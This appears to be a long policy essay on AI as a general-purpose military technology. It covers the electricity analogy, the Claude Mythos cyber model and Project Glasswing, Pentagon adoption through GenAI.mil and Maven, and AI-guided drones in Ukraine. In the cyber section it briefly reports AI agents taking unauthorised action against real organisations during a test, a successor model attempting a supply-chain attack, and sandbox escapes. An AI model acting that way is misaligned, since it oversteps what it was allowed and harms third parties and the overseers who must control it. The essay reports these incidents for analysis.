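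Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast general-purpose technologies with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until the market was full. Ding and Dafoe also leave aircraft engines out of this category, along with nuclear fission, which militaries use mainly in nuclear weapons. They admit the boundary is fuzzy, and some scholars count aircraft as general-purpose.

### Searchlights instead of death rays

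Ding and Dafoe expect a general-purpose technology to affect armed forces through many small improvements, which makes its effects hard to foresee. Early writers on electricity expected a war-winning weapon. In 1889 a trade journal imagined engines that would give enemy soldiers electric shocks, and in 1911 a magazine predicted that by 1950 guns and explosives would be as obsolete as the bow and arrow. British officials still had such a weapon in mind in 1935, when they asked Watson-Watt about a death ray.

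Armed forces used electricity mainly to see, communicate and control their weapons. The French turned searchlights on the Prussians besieging Paris in 1870, and the American government bought 1,300 telephone sets for its forces in 1905. Even the battleship Dreadnought, which historians usually treat as an invention in its own right, depended on electrical range finders and communications. These systems let one control station direct all the heavy guns together at long range.

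Even experts misjudged the military uses of electricity. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer with more than 130 inventions, foresaw warships with complete electrical systems. But according to the 2021 draft, he wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Ten years later, British radio intelligence was tracking German ships.

Electricity also strengthened armed forces indirectly, by making civilian factories more productive. Britain had 154 military airplanes in August 1914, and four years later its factories were turning out 30,000 a year. In the United States, the War Industries Board restricted civilian use of electricity in key industrial centers so that arms makers could have it. Electricity's contribution to this output is hard to estimate, because a government that buys aircraft almost without limit will get more of them however the factories are powered. Ding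 and Dafoe acknowledge that some economists question how much electrification raised productivity.

### How long did the armed forces take?

Ding and Dafoe also expect the largest military effects to come only after a long delay. Their draft gives these dates.

| Use of electricity | First equipped | First used in war | Widely adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in navies | 1900 (Britain) | 1904–05 | 1914 (Britain) |
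| Radio in air forces | 1916–18 | First World War, with poor results | 1938 (Germany) |
| Electric firing of naval guns | Early 1870s (Britain) | 1914–18 | 1914 (half the British battle fleet) |
| Electrically powered army machine guns | 1950s (United States) | 1960s | 1960s |

The dates give the argument mixed support. The British navy began firing guns electrically about 40 years before half its battle fleet had the advanced version, in which one trigger fired all the guns together. But the navy took only 14 years to go from its first radios to wide use, and the American army took about 10 with its machine guns. Ding and Dafoe say the submarine, unlike electricity, had a short delay. But the first modern submarine entered service in 1900 and every leading navy had a substantial fleet by 1913, so submarines spread about as fast as naval radio.

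The evidence better supports a weaker version of the claim, that the total effect of electricity kept growing long after its first uses were routine. A navy that had mastered radio by 1914, for example, had yet to adopt radar. First-class British warships carried three dynamos, or generators, in the 1880s. By 1960 electrical equipment accounted for 30 percent of the cost of a British warship.

Skilled people were one of the main shortages. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. In 1942 the British army created a corps to maintain its electrical and mechanical equipment, which had 158,000 members by May 1945. Pride also caused delays. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority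 at sea.

### Why Russia had good submarines and few telephones

In August 1914 the German army destroyed a Russian army at Tannenberg, in East Prussia, and took 100,000 prisoners. One of the two main Russian armies in the battle had only 25 telephones. The Russians also lacked the skills to encrypt their radio messages properly, so the Germans could read their marching orders.

The Russian armed forces had tried hard to adopt electricity by training scientists, subsidizing companies and testing equipment. They had good electric mines as early as the Crimean War of the 1850s, and in 1904 they jammed Japanese naval radios. But Russia had no leading electrical company and bought transformers and measuring instruments abroad. When the First World War cut off those imports, Russian industry could not replace them. Russia took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had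 in 1910.

Ding and Dafoe use submarines to test whether Russia lagged in electrical equipment simply because it was poor or its officers were backward. Russia entered the war with 18 diesel-electric submarines, and its best classes matched foreign ones. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships in total, while Russian boats of the Bars class sank eight in 1916 and 1917. Russia therefore kept up much better in submarines than in electrical equipment, even though its civilian shipbuilding industry was also weak.

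This comparison is clever but not conclusive. Finding skilled crews for 18 submarines is much easier than finding telephones and trained operators for an army of millions, so the gap may partly reflect the number of people involved. The submarines also depended on German engines. Still, the Russian case is good evidence that an armed force can want and understand a technology but fail to adopt it because the civilian economy cannot supply enough equipment and people.

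### How this differs from the blitzkrieg model

In the blitzkrieg model, the decisive differences lie inside the armed forces. Ding and Dafoe think that with a general-purpose technology, much of the difference arises earlier, in universities, companies and power stations. An army with excellent doctrine but few electricians would still have struggled in 1914.

A defense ministry following the blitzkrieg model would run exercises and promote officers with new ideas. Ding and Dafoe would also have it train many more engineers and follow civilian standards. The US Army, for example, at first preferred direct current for its coastal forts while civilian companies were moving to alternating current. It eventually adopted the civilian standard because of the cost of maintaining separate power systems.

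This account does not fully explain radar. German manufacturing electrified about as fast as American manufacturing, and German engineers built excellent radar sets, yet Britain made much better use of its own sets. Industry seems to explain the gap between Britain and Russia in 1914. But Britain and Germany both had strong electrical industries in 1940, and the gap between them came from differences in organization.

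Ding and Dafoe also disagree with Horowitz about who gains from AI. Horowitz thinks civilian companies will spread AI quickly from country to country, which could narrow military gaps. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he expects AI's general-purpose character to limit first-mover advantages in most applications. Ding and Dafoe reply that buying one dynamo did not electrify an army. They argue that AI could reinforce the existing balance of power if the strongest armed forces also have the best links to a strong civilian AI industry. They expect a large supply of ordinary AI engineers to matter more than a few star researchers.

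This conclusion depends on how strong the links are between each country's armed forces and its civilian information technology sector. Ding and Dafoe cite a 2013 book for the view that these links were weak in China. If they became stronger than the American ones, the same theory would favor China.

### Software does not need new power lines

Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI from breakthroughs in the early 2010s. If it follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. But AI may spread faster, because electric companies had to build power stations and string wires, while AI reaches people through computers and networks they already have. Anthropic (2025), which sells AI, makes this argument and notes that electricity took over 30 years to spread from cities to farm households. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that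 80 percent of students at one elite college were using AI within two years of ChatGPT's release.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, compare how quickly several technologies spread, counting from the first usable product. For AI they start with GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Seven years later, 45 percent of employed American adults were using generative AI for work. Personal computers took sixteen years to reach that level, while the internet took about as long as AI. Electric motors supplied only a tenth of factory power eight years after the first long-distance line from Niagara Falls opened in 1896. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI as spreading faster than the internet, but it counts from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

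On either count, electricity's timetable looks too slow for work that people do on computers. Ding and Dafoe mention evidence that productivity gains have come sooner with newer technologies. But a company may need years to reorganize around a chatbot that a person can start using in an afternoon. By October 2026, 24 percent of American businesses with employees were using AI in at least one part of their work. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, expects AI's full economic effect to take time and to depend partly on organization.

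The objection is even weaker for machines. In their report for RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that changing the physical world requires robots, factories and other infrastructure, which take time to build. An armed force might therefore adopt AI quickly for intelligence analysis and much more slowly for its ships and vehicles.

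More than half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates use AI, compared with under 10 percent in many poorer countries. This supports Ding and Dafoe's view that a technology can spread quickly without closing the gaps between countries.

### What if AI replaces the electricians?

In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) accepts that AI is becoming a general-purpose technology, and that such technologies usually change economies and armed forces gradually and unevenly. He adds that AI could become what he calls a revolutionary technology. If it eventually replaces human labor in most areas, he thinks electricity will be too modest a comparison, and the closest precedents will be the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution.

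This possibility matters for Ding and Dafoe's theory because much of the delay they describe came from a shortage of skilled people. A sufficiently capable AI might do an electrician's job, or at least a programmer's, whereas a dynamo could not train people to do either. Sarma and colleagues report a similar argument from people who expect rapid change, who say that very capable systems could solve the problems that come with adopting them. A country with few engineers could then catch up faster than Russia did, provided it could get the AI and the computers to run it. Those computers would still have to be manufactured somewhere, as Russia's transformers were.

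But a revolutionary technology can be slow to take effect. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, finds that steam had a big effect on productivity, but only after a long lag. He argues that the Industrial Revolution mattered less for quick gains than for giving people a new way to invent things. Garfinkel's distinction is mainly about the size of the change, and his historical examples unfolded over generations or longer.

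### What each side should expect by now

If Ding and Dafoe are right, armed forces at the end of 2026 should have many scattered uses of AI, mostly in intelligence, communications, logistics and decision support. They should also be short of people who can adapt commercial models to military work. The balance of power should have changed little, and countries with weak AI industries should be falling further behind. A single AI application that suddenly changed the balance would count heavily against the theory.

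People who expect AI to spread much faster than electricity did can already point to its use at work, but they should also expect organizations to be changing how they operate, with measurable results soon. In American data up to early 2026, Esposito and Zhang found no clear difference in job gains or losses between industries more and less exposed to language models. They caution that this result is consistent both with AI's effects spreading over about seven years and with AI having no effect on employment.

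Under Garfinkel's larger possibility, demand for human work would fall across most of the economy, though he does not predict when. The closest example so far is a decline in employment among young workers. Esposito and Zhang cite figures from the data company Revelio Labs showing that, by August 2026, employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen 20 percent behind that in less exposed ones. The gap for workers of all ages was 7 percent. In an armed force, the equivalent would be units that could do the same job with far fewer specialists.

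## Claude Mythos: a cyber capability that came with a new model

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its ability to attack software came from general skill at coding and reasoning. Anthropic had not built it as a weapon. Ding and Dafoe's theory implies that a single use of AI is unlikely to arrive suddenly and matter immediately. Mythos is the strongest candidate so far for such a use, and the closest AI has come to the nuclear model.

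### What the model could do

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method for using it. Developers fix the flaw with a patch. In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic used Mythos to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. *Anthropic’s Nuclear Bomb* (Krishnan, 2026) describes Anthropic engineers with no security training who left the model working overnight and found finished exploits in the morning.

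Anthropic's own tests showed a large improvement over its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos scored 83.1 percent on CyberGym, a benchmark built from real vulnerabilities, compared with 66.6 percent for Opus 4.6.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran separate tests. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally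 set off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models write exploits. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90 percent confidence interval, 3 to 13 months). Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos was better at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million of free use, so they may have found more flaws because they were looking harder. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited open-source project, had already tried several AI scanners. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms.

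In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) was blunter, calling it "just not true" that Mythos was better at finding vulnerabilities than other models. Mozilla's experience is evidence against this. While testing Mythos, it fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier, though Mozilla may also have searched harder. Mythos's clearest advance was in turning known flaws into working exploits, which also helps defenders because an exploit proves that a flaw is real.

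### Who was allowed to use it

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview through a program called Project Glasswing, which began with eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. They were supposed to find and fix flaws in their software before anyone hostile had a similar model. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations, including some in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October, it introduced three levels of access for vetted security professionals.

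In the nuclear model, the state where an invention appears controls it, as the US government did in 1945 when it owned the bomb, the factories and the bombers. Mythos belonged to a private company, Anthropic, which in April 2026 chose who could use it. Anthropic had briefed two government agencies before the launch, according to Krishnan. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, said in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* that he did not know what arrangement the company had with the government. He compared Glasswing to the process by which American officials decide whether to report a flaw they have found or keep it for their own operations.

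Mythos had practical effects at least as quickly as the bomb did after Trinity. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organizations was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. As in 1945, much of the preparation was already complete. The vulnerable programs were running on connected computers worldwide, so nobody needed a delivery system like the B-29, and the partners already had security teams. Earlier models had also been improving fast. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute's February estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

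### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers. The maintainers had patched 97, according to figures quoted by Openwall (2026). By November 2, the company had reported 5,087 and maintainers had patched 629, or about one in eight (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible vulnerabilities, but outside experts had checked only 6,376. They confirmed 94 percent of those, so human review was the main cause of delay in reporting.

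*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a lower figure for fixes. It counted 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Only 15 of these were new since September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings. Neither this figure nor the higher one shows how many users have installed the patches.

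Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Companies fixing their own code did better. Customers of an Anthropic security product patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale. The two sets of flaws may differ in difficulty, but the comparison favors the blitzkrieg model. A company can tell its staff to change its own code, while a volunteer maintainer first has to work through a stranger's report.

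Other organizations could do little even with a good report. Krishnan writes that most water utilities and hospital networks cannot afford the security staff to act on one quickly. Buchanan said that critical infrastructure operators may run their systems for months or years without stopping, so they cannot install updates every week. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber policy official who joined him in the interview, added that some companies no longer support software their customers still use.

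An intelligence agency would also need more than a list of flaws. It has to pick targets, stay unnoticed once inside, and use what it finds. Sulmeyer thought AI might help least with producing the final effect. The agency would also have to keep the model under control. AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber test its AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organizations without permission. AISI later examined why Mythos 5, the successor released in June, had attempted a software supply-chain attack. An agent that behaved this way could expose a secret operation.

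Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, had complained about the government's readiness in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* in July 2025. He argued that the Pentagon neglects cyber operations because the Army, Navy, Air Force and Space Force each favor their own kind of warfare, and no service exists to argue for cyber. Officials knew AI was important, he said, but needed "to get out of bed". In June 2026, intelligence leaders from the United States and four close allies warned that AI models were months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington was slowing preparations.

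### Can anyone coerce a rival with it?

Nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos, Krishnan, an intelligence officer in the US Navy Reserve, called it the company's "nuclear moment." He was comparing its power to coerce with that of nuclear weapons, not the number of people it could kill. Nuclear weapons let a state coerce others without first defeating them in battle, and he thought Mythos would give nearly anyone a kind of coercive power that only the strongest governments had held before.

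Buchanan expects states to use a model like Mythos quietly, probably to collect intelligence and prepare access to enemy systems. They would want to keep the capability secret so that nobody looked for the flaws it relied on. He has long argued that cyber operations are good for "shaping", which he compares to stealing a card or stacking the deck, but poor for signaling, which tries to change how the other side plays its hand. Having such a model might add to a country's status and so deter adversaries a little, but he does not think it changes the character of cyber operations.

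Buchanan's argument is more convincing for relations between states. The United States could destroy Hiroshima and then threaten to do the same elsewhere, because seeing one bomb did not help Japan stop the next. But a government that demonstrates a software flaw gives its rival a chance to fix it. Sulmeyer thought Mythos could give Ukraine an advantage if Russia lacked it, but cyberattacks have so far had much less effect on the battlefield in that war than electronic warfare such as jamming.

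Krishnan has a better case with criminals. Ransomware gangs already coerce people openly, as DarkSide did when it attacked the American company Colonial Pipeline in 2021. A gang only needs its victim to pay before recovering, so its threat doesn't have to last. By November, there was little sign of a surge. Attackers had exploited two of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. That figure excludes any flaws that attackers found themselves and kept secret.

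Danzig described the first mover's advantage in this field as "significant but perishable". The first state to gain the capability can repair its own systems before others attack them, and it can plant exploits in a rival's software to deter an attack. This second use is closer to signaling than Buchanan would expect, since the rival has to suspect that the exploits are there. But the deterrent could outlast the state's lead, because hidden access remains useful until someone finds it, even after the rival has an equally good model.

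### How long the lead lasted

According to Krishnan, Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. Krishnan considered 18 months optimistic. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The results below come from The Decoder, Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026), and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

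| 2026 | Rival model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, US) | AISI's expert tasks | 71.4%, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview |
| July | Kimi K3 (Moonshot, China) | Joint British and American assessment | 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top US models |
| October | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, China) | 13 multi-stage attacks set by the security firm Irregular | Completed 3 at least once |

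AISI published its results for GPT-5.5 on April 30, 23 days after the Mythos announcement. Willison (2026) noted in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities* that anyone could already use the model. GPT-5.5 took over the simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos. Mythos's lead therefore looks shorter than the 24 days between the Trinity test and the bombing of Nagasaki.

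But AISI had tested an early version of Mythos. A newer version took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that no other model had completed. Glasswing's partners also had a stronger version, according to Epoch AI. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend and Mythos was about seven months ahead. At the earlier pace of progress, Mythos's lead over GPT-5.5 would be roughly four months, with a wide margin of error.

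China's best models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, equaled Mythos in some bug-finding. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Both assessments can be right, because Mythos's own advantage was least clear in finding bugs.

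In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the smaller gap had held for Mythos, an open-weight model would have matched it between August and early November. At the end of October, GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model Irregular had tested, still trailed the leading models.

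These results suggest that Anthropic led OpenAI by a few months at most and open-weight developers by about six months or more, compared with 49 months for the American atomic monopoly. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic released a model better at finding bugs in November. A rival that had only reached the April standard by then would still have been behind.

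Whether attackers have a model as capable as the best one in April matters more to defenders than how far that model trails the current leader, because a gang with April's capability can still attack an unpatched hospital. Open-weight models are also hard to restrict. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. By early November, Glasswing had given defenders about seven months to fix flaws, and open-source maintainers had patched only an eighth of those reported to them.

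### Copying a model by asking it questions

One reason a lead in AI may be short is distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions or tasks, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is cheaper than discovering good solutions by trial and error. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

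OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models. Even if the accusations are right, it is hard to tell how much the copying helped, because these companies also do their own research.

Klaus Fuchs had to work inside Los Alamos to pass on the implosion design, but a company can distill a model through ordinary customer accounts. Anthropic's restrictions on access to Mythos should therefore have made it harder to copy than a model on general sale. A company that distills a model also still needs computers, much as Soviet scientists with the American design still needed plutonium. Buchanan thought Mythos had required an enormous amount of computing power, and that export controls on chips would limit who could build something similar for a while.

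## Armed forces adopting AI, 2025–2026

In December 2025 the US Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a website where its 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors could use commercial AI models. About seven months later, almost 1.7 million people had tried it. Access is the easiest part of adoption to count, but it doesn't show whether people use the models regularly, whether units have reorganized around them, or whether the models have helped in combat.

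### GenAI.mil

James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, said that only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. They mostly had models built by military laboratories, according to Harper (2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). The July figure below comes from Kelley (2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), and the weekly figure comes from Graham (2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

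| Date | People | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 80,000 | Users of any generative AI in the department |
| July 2026 | Almost 1.7 million | Users of GenAI.mil |
| September 2026 (Mazol) | 1.7 million | People who have ever used GenAI.mil |
| September 2026 (Mazol) | About 500,000 | People who use generative AI almost every day |
| September 2026 (another official) | Over 2 million | Users of GenAI.mil in one week |

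Officials gave the three September figures within days of each other, but they can't all be right, because the number of people who used the site in one week can't exceed the number who have ever used it. Mazol may have been repeating July's total. His estimate of frequent users is more informative, and means about one person in six uses AI nearly every day.

Most Pentagon personnel who use AI seem to use it for paperwork. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department's version of ChatGPT is for unclassified documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration, and for tasks such as filling out travel forms. By April, personnel had also built 100,000 agents, programs that carry out a series of steps for them. Emil Michael, the department's research chief, said AI could draft in five hours a report to Congress that would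 otherwise take 200 hours of staff time (Fortune, 2026). The department owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020. If AI saved that much time on every one, it would free about 140 full-time workers, a useful but small number in an organization of 3 million.

New models were slow to reach GenAI.mil. When the site opened with Google's Gemini, officials said that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived nearly nine months later, on August 31, 2026, and Claude never did, because of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that each model had to meet the department's security standard for sensitive unclassified data, which took months of testing for ChatGPT. A nine-month approval process can delay a military by more than the few months by which Mythos put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI.

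Mazol also wants to put frontier models on secret and top-secret networks, but those networks need their own computers. The department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data center, so it has asked Congress to pay for government-owned data centers, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. This obstacle is more like the missing power stations and telephones in Ding and Dafoe's account of electricity than a failure of doctrine.

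### Oversight, and a new name

The Pentagon gave people access to AI much faster than it hired people to oversee it. Its program for making AI safe and trustworthy is called Responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the program in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026. By February, only three of the ten authorized jobs in the central office were filled, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring.

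Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) quotes more of the findings. The council coordinating the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four organizations had problems during that time that they thought the council could have helped with. By April 2026 the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks it set itself in 2022. The Marine Corps reported that the program's tools were not available on classified systems. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage.

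The department had argued that people would adopt AI faster if they trusted it. Office workers seem to have needed little persuading to use GenAI.mil. The shortage of overseers may matter more for other uses, such as automatic target recognition, where a mistake can kill people. The department reported 378 uses of AI in February, which fits Ding and Dafoe's expectation of many scattered applications, though the number doesn't show how many are important.

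The Pentagon's central AI office has been reorganized repeatedly. Its head reported to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025, when the department moved the office under its research chief. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the office's predecessor, said the move signaled to the force that AI "isn't a priority", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. Supporters replied that the move was a step toward a single AI-first effort across the department.

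On November 13, 2026, the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office. In September, President Trump had ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which his order defined as covering the same technologies, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The new name therefore does not mark a technical advance. General Taylor also chose the name "Pentomic" for effect, but he reorganized fifteen divisions to go with it. Later in November, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026), the department would not confirm who was running Maven, its most important AI program, and an anonymous source said that several other senior jobs were empty.

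On September 30 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a potentially larger change, an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star general. Former defense officials called the plans ripe for waste and fraud, according to a report by The Intercept cited in Bot Mutiny.

### Maven and the war with Iran

Maven began in 2017 as a project to pick out objects in images and video. The current version, the Maven Smart System from the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence so that commanders can find and rank targets in one place. An official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

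The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Senior American officials have said that Maven identified high-priority targets and helped choose the weapons for them, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. In the first 24 hours, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says this was ten times what was possible before the system existed. By the White House's count, the number of targets struck passed 13,000 in 38 days.

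These numbers depend on the supply of aircraft, missiles and bombs as well as on the software. The pace fell after the first day. The 12,000 targets over the next 37 days average about 325 a day, a third of the first day's number. Planners can prepare the first day's targets long before a war, so the later rate is probably a better guide to what the system can do during fighting, although a shortage of worthwhile targets or weapons could also have lowered it.

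The role of frontier models is less certain, because most public information about it comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Washington Post. They said Claude, used inside Maven, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder describes this as the first large-scale use of generative AI in combat. Two of the Post's sources said most American military units had come to use Claude and Maven together daily, according to Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*. No public count shows how many of Claude's suggestions commanders accepted, or how many were wrong.

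On the first day, a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. American officials told the New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding alone does not show whether Maven was involved in choosing the school.

Claude was a recent addition to Maven, but the Pentagon had been bringing AI into targeting for nearly nine years. As with the 509th in 1945, the new technology had a quick effect because it joined a large force that already worked. Maven's users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, and the Marine Corps widened access again in October. Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, said that operational units take the process Maven supports and "reconstruct it" to improve it. If he is right, the units are following the blitzkrieg model. But he was promoting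 his own program, and he gave no example of a unit that had changed its structure.

The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Nearly nine months later, his son led the country, Iran was still attacking American forces, and few oil tanker crews dared to use the Strait of Hormuz, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The AI systems mostly did their intended job of producing targets. The people who started the war had to judge whether destroying those targets would make Iran give in. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. German planners made a similar mistake after their fast victory over France.

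### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

The clearest numbers on how AI helps soldiers come from Ukraine. Both sides use first-person-view drones, small aircraft carrying explosives that a pilot steers by radio while watching the camera feed through goggles. Jamming can cut the signal just before the drone hits. AI guidance software recognizes the target and steers the last stretch without the signal.

Shashank Joshi, defense editor of The Economist, gave hit rates in *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, a 2025 interview with Schneider. The last column follows from his figures.

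| Who is flying | Hit rate | Drones needed for 100 hits |
|---|---|---|
| Average pilot | 15–20% | 500–670 |
| Pilot in a well-trained elite unit | 70–75% | 133–143 |
| Pilot with AI guidance and about 30 minutes' training | Over 80% | Fewer than 125 |

An army that relies on average pilots could therefore pay four times as much for a guided drone as for an unguided one and still spend no more per hit. For an elite unit, the guidance is worth much less, perhaps a tenth of the price of a drone. AI guidance matters mainly because elite pilots are scarce and take a long time to train.

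Joshi heard the figures for human pilots from Ukrainian operators, but the figure for AI seems to come from the organizations building the guidance, which have an interest in reporting a high number. The AI figure may also leave out drones that never get close enough to use the guidance. If the enemy stopped a third of the drones on the way, an 80 percent hit rate for the rest would mean 53 percent overall, still about three times the average pilot's rate. Equipment on both sides has changed quickly since 2025, so all of these rates have probably changed too.

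Half an hour of training covers only the pilot's part of the job. Somebody still has to find the target, arm and repair the drones, and keep the crew hidden. To support this work, Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems in 2024. By the time of the interview, the country was building about 1.5 million drones a year, with many Chinese parts. Joshi said it had managed this by using its strong information technology industry for the war and ignoring safety rules that would stop an explosives factory from opening next to a town. By then, strike drones had overtaken artillery as the main cause of casualties.

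Russia adapted too, and from 2024 it flew drones controlled through a long fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. Ukraine then copied them. The cable solves the jamming problem without AI, but the pilot still has to steer all the way to the target, so it saves little training. Russian troops also covered vehicles and roads with cages and nets, which can stop a drone however it is guided. Rubicon, a special Russian drone unit, hunts Ukrainian drone crews, because even a drone that can steer itself on the final approach needs people to launch it.

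Drones are also harder to jam when the guidance takes over farther from the target. Early versions took over for the last 100 to 300 meters, but by 2025 some worked from 2 kilometers away, beyond the reach of any plausible jammer near the target. Michael Horowitz, who joined Joshi in the interview, expected Russia to be able to fit similar guidance to the long-range Shahed drones it fires at Ukraine. Joshi cautioned that the software's task is easy on an open battlefield where nearly every moving vehicle is a military target, and he was much less confident about how it would perform in cities.

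### China's "intelligentization"

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have fought no major war since 1979, so most of the evidence about them comes from their officers' writing. They call rebuilding the military around AI "intelligentization". Xi Jinping used the word three times in his speech to the Communist Party congress in October 2022, after it had not appeared at the previous congress in 2017.

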